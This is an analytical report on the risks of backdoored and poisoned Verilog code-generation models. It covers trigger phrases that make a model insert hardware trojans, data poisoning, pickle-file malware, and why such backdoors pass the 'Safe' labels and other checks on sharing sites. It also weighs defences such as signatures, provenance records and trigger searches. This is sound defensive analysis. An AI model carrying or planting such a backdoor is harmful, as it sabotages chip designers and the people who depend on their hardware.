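Rezakhani and colleagues say a design house might run an RTL model on its own machines because its designs are confidential, cloud services cost money, and remote requests add delay. They argue that few companies can assemble a large, clean dataset, so some will rely on compact models that others have fine-tuned. Cui and colleagues add that a closed commercial model is harder to customise.

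These arguments concern companies' incentives and aren't evidence of what companies actually do. A company can also run a model locally without using a stranger's RTL model. Wang and colleagues list a model that Nvidia built from Meta's Llama 2 with its own internal data, and a debugging model trained on 92,143 pieces of Huawei's hardware code. A company that trains a model on its own data still has to trust the general model it starts from, but outsiders can't plant files in that private data.

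Performance was another reason to choose a specialised model. According to Hugging Face's *CodeV-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B* page, CodeV-R1 solved 68.8% of VerilogEval's specification tasks, compared with 62.5% for GPT-4o. But the commercial chip-design agents of 2026 use much stronger models than GPT-4o.

Download counts suggest modest and uneven interest:

| Item | Date | Count shown on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
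| RTLCoder model | July 2024 | 23,461 in a month |
| RTLCoder model | March 2025 | 211, unlabelled |
| VeriGen model, 6 billion parameters | February 2025 | 46 in a month |
| OriGen model | April 2025 | 75, unlabelled |
| OriGen dataset | April 2025 | 98, unlabelled |
| Copy of the VeriGen dataset | June 2026 | 17 in a month |

The large figure comes from the *RTLCoder-Deepseek-v1.1* page on Hugging Face, and the much smaller one comes from a user's activity page on the same site eight months later. The unlabelled numbers are probably downloads too. If so, a class or an automated script could explain the July peak. The VeriGen figure is from Hugging Face's *fine tuned codegen 6B Verilog* page, and the OriGen figures are from its developer's page there. Most of these counts are too old to describe current use. A download also doesn't mean that anyone used the model for a real chip, and a company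 can download a model once and use it thousands of times.

### Unwanted data that nobody noticed

Benchmark contamination is indirect evidence that developers don't know everything in their training data. A benchmark is contaminated when a model has already seen its problems and answers in training, so the model's score overstates its ability. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested Verilog models for contamination in *VeriContaminated* and concluded that it is a critical concern. In their May 2026 survey, Knechtel and colleagues summarise the finding as near-100% contamination for benchmarks such as VerilogEval in most commercial models.

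One of the tests, Min-K%, looks at the tokens in a text that the model finds least likely:

score = average of log P(token) over the k% least likely tokens

A model that has memorised a text should assign low probability to few of its tokens, so a high score suggests that the text was in its training data. In a second test, CDD, the model answers the same problem many times, and very similar answers count as a sign of memorisation.

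In *SALAD*, Wang and colleagues applied both tests to a model they had fine-tuned only on RTLCoder and regarded as clean:

| Designs | Min-K% | CDD |
|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | 94% | 70% |
| RTLLM, another benchmark | 100% | 68% |
| Designs from public GitHub repositories | 91% | 39% |

Some of these designs may have been in the data Meta used to train the underlying Llama model. But the two tests disagree widely, and simple Verilog is predictable enough that a model could assign high probability to a standard counter it had never seen. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding. Running both tests on newly written designs would show how often they wrongly identify a design as training data.

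In a copy of VeriGen's data that another account posted on Hugging Face, several files carry a notice that they contain confidential and proprietary information of the chip company Xilinx. Anyone who read those files would see the notice, but the filters checked only length, duplicates and module keywords.

This evidence shows that unwanted material gets into datasets, but not that anyone has poisoned one, because benchmark problems and company files can spread through ordinary copying. Deliberate poisoning is also harder than accidental contamination. A popular benchmark appears in many places on the internet, whereas an attacker has to get enough specially prepared examples into one dataset and keep the trigger phrase linked to the payload. But poison is harder to detect, since researchers can test for the known text of a benchmark but not for an unknown payload.

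### Malicious files and backdoored weights

A "malicious model" on a sharing site may be a file that attacks the computer that loads it, or a model whose weights make it write harmful output. Many older models use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding data and can also run other commands. An attacker can use it to install malware as soon as someone loads the file.

Hugging Face checks for this danger. Its file list for *RTLCoder-Deepseek-v1.1* shows the functions that the pickle file calls, including two that PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, uses to load ordinary weights. A backdoored RTL model would pass the same check, because the backdoor is in the weights and loading them requires no unusual function. In the file list for *fine-tuned-codegen-6B-Verilog*, Hugging Face labels the licence, the readme and the model archive "Safe", but the label does not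 apply to the Verilog that the model writes.

Newer formats that store only numbers remove pickle's risk, but users can bring back a similar one by running code from a model's repository. The loading instructions for *chipforge-llm*, a LoRA adapter for Verilog on Hugging Face, turn on an option that allows this for the base model's repository. That repository belongs to Nvidia, so the immediate risk may be small. The adapter has about 4.5 million trained parameters, or 0.015% of the base model. Its page describes the training data as 36,321 Verilog modules below a certain length, which is not enough for a user to check where they came from.

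The published evidence for backdoored RTL models comes from laboratories. The passages on backdoors in the May 2026 survey and in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) describe no real incident. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successfully backdoored model would look normal to almost everyone who used it.

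### How serious the risk is

Experts' warnings have become stronger since 2024. That year, Wang and colleagues wrote that untrusted datasets could lead to unreliable models and vulnerable designs, but left this as a topic for future research. They discussed in more detail the risk of an attacker asking a language model to help insert a trojan. By May 2026, Knechtel and colleagues were warning that reliance on public GitHub data can expose models to "severe data poisoning", and their August review repeats the warning.

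*RTL-Breaker* was the main new evidence between the first two assessments, and the three papers share several authors with it. They are informed opinions, but not three independent confirmations. The August review also describes the defences generously, crediting both parts of SafeTune with lowering the attack success rate although data cleaning contributed little.

The case for doubt is that several things have to go right for the attacker. A rough count of sabotaged designs that reach a product is

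requests × share with the trigger phrase × ASR × share that pass all checks

Suppose a company makes 10,000 requests, 0.5% of them contain the trigger phrase, the attack success rate is 90%, and one sabotaged design in ten gets through testing and review. On average, 4.5 sabotaged designs would get through. If only one in a hundred gets through, the average falls to 0.45, so most companies of that size would have none. For many trojans, the attacker must also find a way to activate the trojan in the finished chip.

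None of the first three factors protects a company well by itself. An attacker can choose a common word as the trigger, and the measured attack success rates are high. The last factor matters most, and it depends on how well the payload is hidden.

An attacker can also insert trojans without a backdoored model. The May survey describes a competition in which people with little hardware expertise used language models to insert serious trojans into designs. Such tools could help someone prepare poisoned training examples, but they also help an insider or outside supplier who can change the design directly and doesn't need to wait for anyone to type a trigger phrase. A backdoored model makes more sense for an attacker who has no such access and wants to reach many companies at once.

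### Signatures, records and scanners

A digital signature lets users check that a model file is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The user recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature using the publisher's public key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check can detect a tampered download or an altered copy posted under another account. However, a backdoored model will still have a valid signature if the publisher is malicious or unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

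*VerilogDB* (2025) records the source, licence and author of its code by repository, so users of the dataset could remove a repository's files if someone found that it was poisoned. The survey of Verilog models calls for provenance tracking, mainly because of copyright.

A record detailed enough to settle copyright questions may not be detailed enough to trace poison. OriGen replaced its original code with rewritten versions, so searching it for the text of a poisoned file would find nothing, even if the rewritten version had kept that file's slow adder. To trace poison, the record would have to link every rewritten design to its source and every model to the exact version of its data. Current model pages give far less detail. RTLCoder's readme is 71 bytes long and contains little more than a link to the paper.

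Records also can't show which repository is malicious. The method in *VeriLadder* might, but Rajabi and colleagues designed it to improve specifications and did not test it on poisoned data. One language model writes a specification for an existing design. A second model builds a circuit from that specification alone, and a formal tool checks whether the circuit is equivalent to the original design. If they differ, the tool returns an input on which they behave differently, and the first model revises the specification.

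If a design hides a trojan, that input would eventually have to involve the activation condition, however rare it is. The specification could then pass only if it described the malicious behaviour in plain language, where a reviewer or another model could spot it. Repeated revision matters because designs without trojans often fail the first comparison. The original instructions were precise enough to rebuild only 26.1% of 14,385 RTLCoder designs, and revision raised this to 78.2%. More than 3,000 designs still failed, too many to treat each one as suspicious. Yang and colleagues' unused signal would also pass the comparison, because it changes no output.

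Scanners that look for backdoors in the weights would help a company that has only the finished model. Research on RTL models has concentrated on other defences. The August review describes two for backdoors, SafeTune and Semantic Consensus Decoding, which work on the data and the prompt. Scanning an RTL model is harder than scanning an image classifier, because a backdoor in a classifier usually makes it choose one of a fixed set of labels, while an RTL payload can be almost any change to almost any circuit.

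A company could instead search for the trigger by trying many words. Testing 10,000 words on 20 kinds of circuit requires 200,000 designs. At 1.5 seconds each, roughly the speed Yang and colleagues reported for a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, that would take about three and a half days. A formal tool could compare each design with one the model wrote without the extra word. Ordinary mistakes would cause many differences, so the company would have to repeat the suspicious cases and look for a change that recurs. This search covers only single words. Testing every pair of them would take about 48 years on that card, and the trigger could also be a naming convention not on the list.
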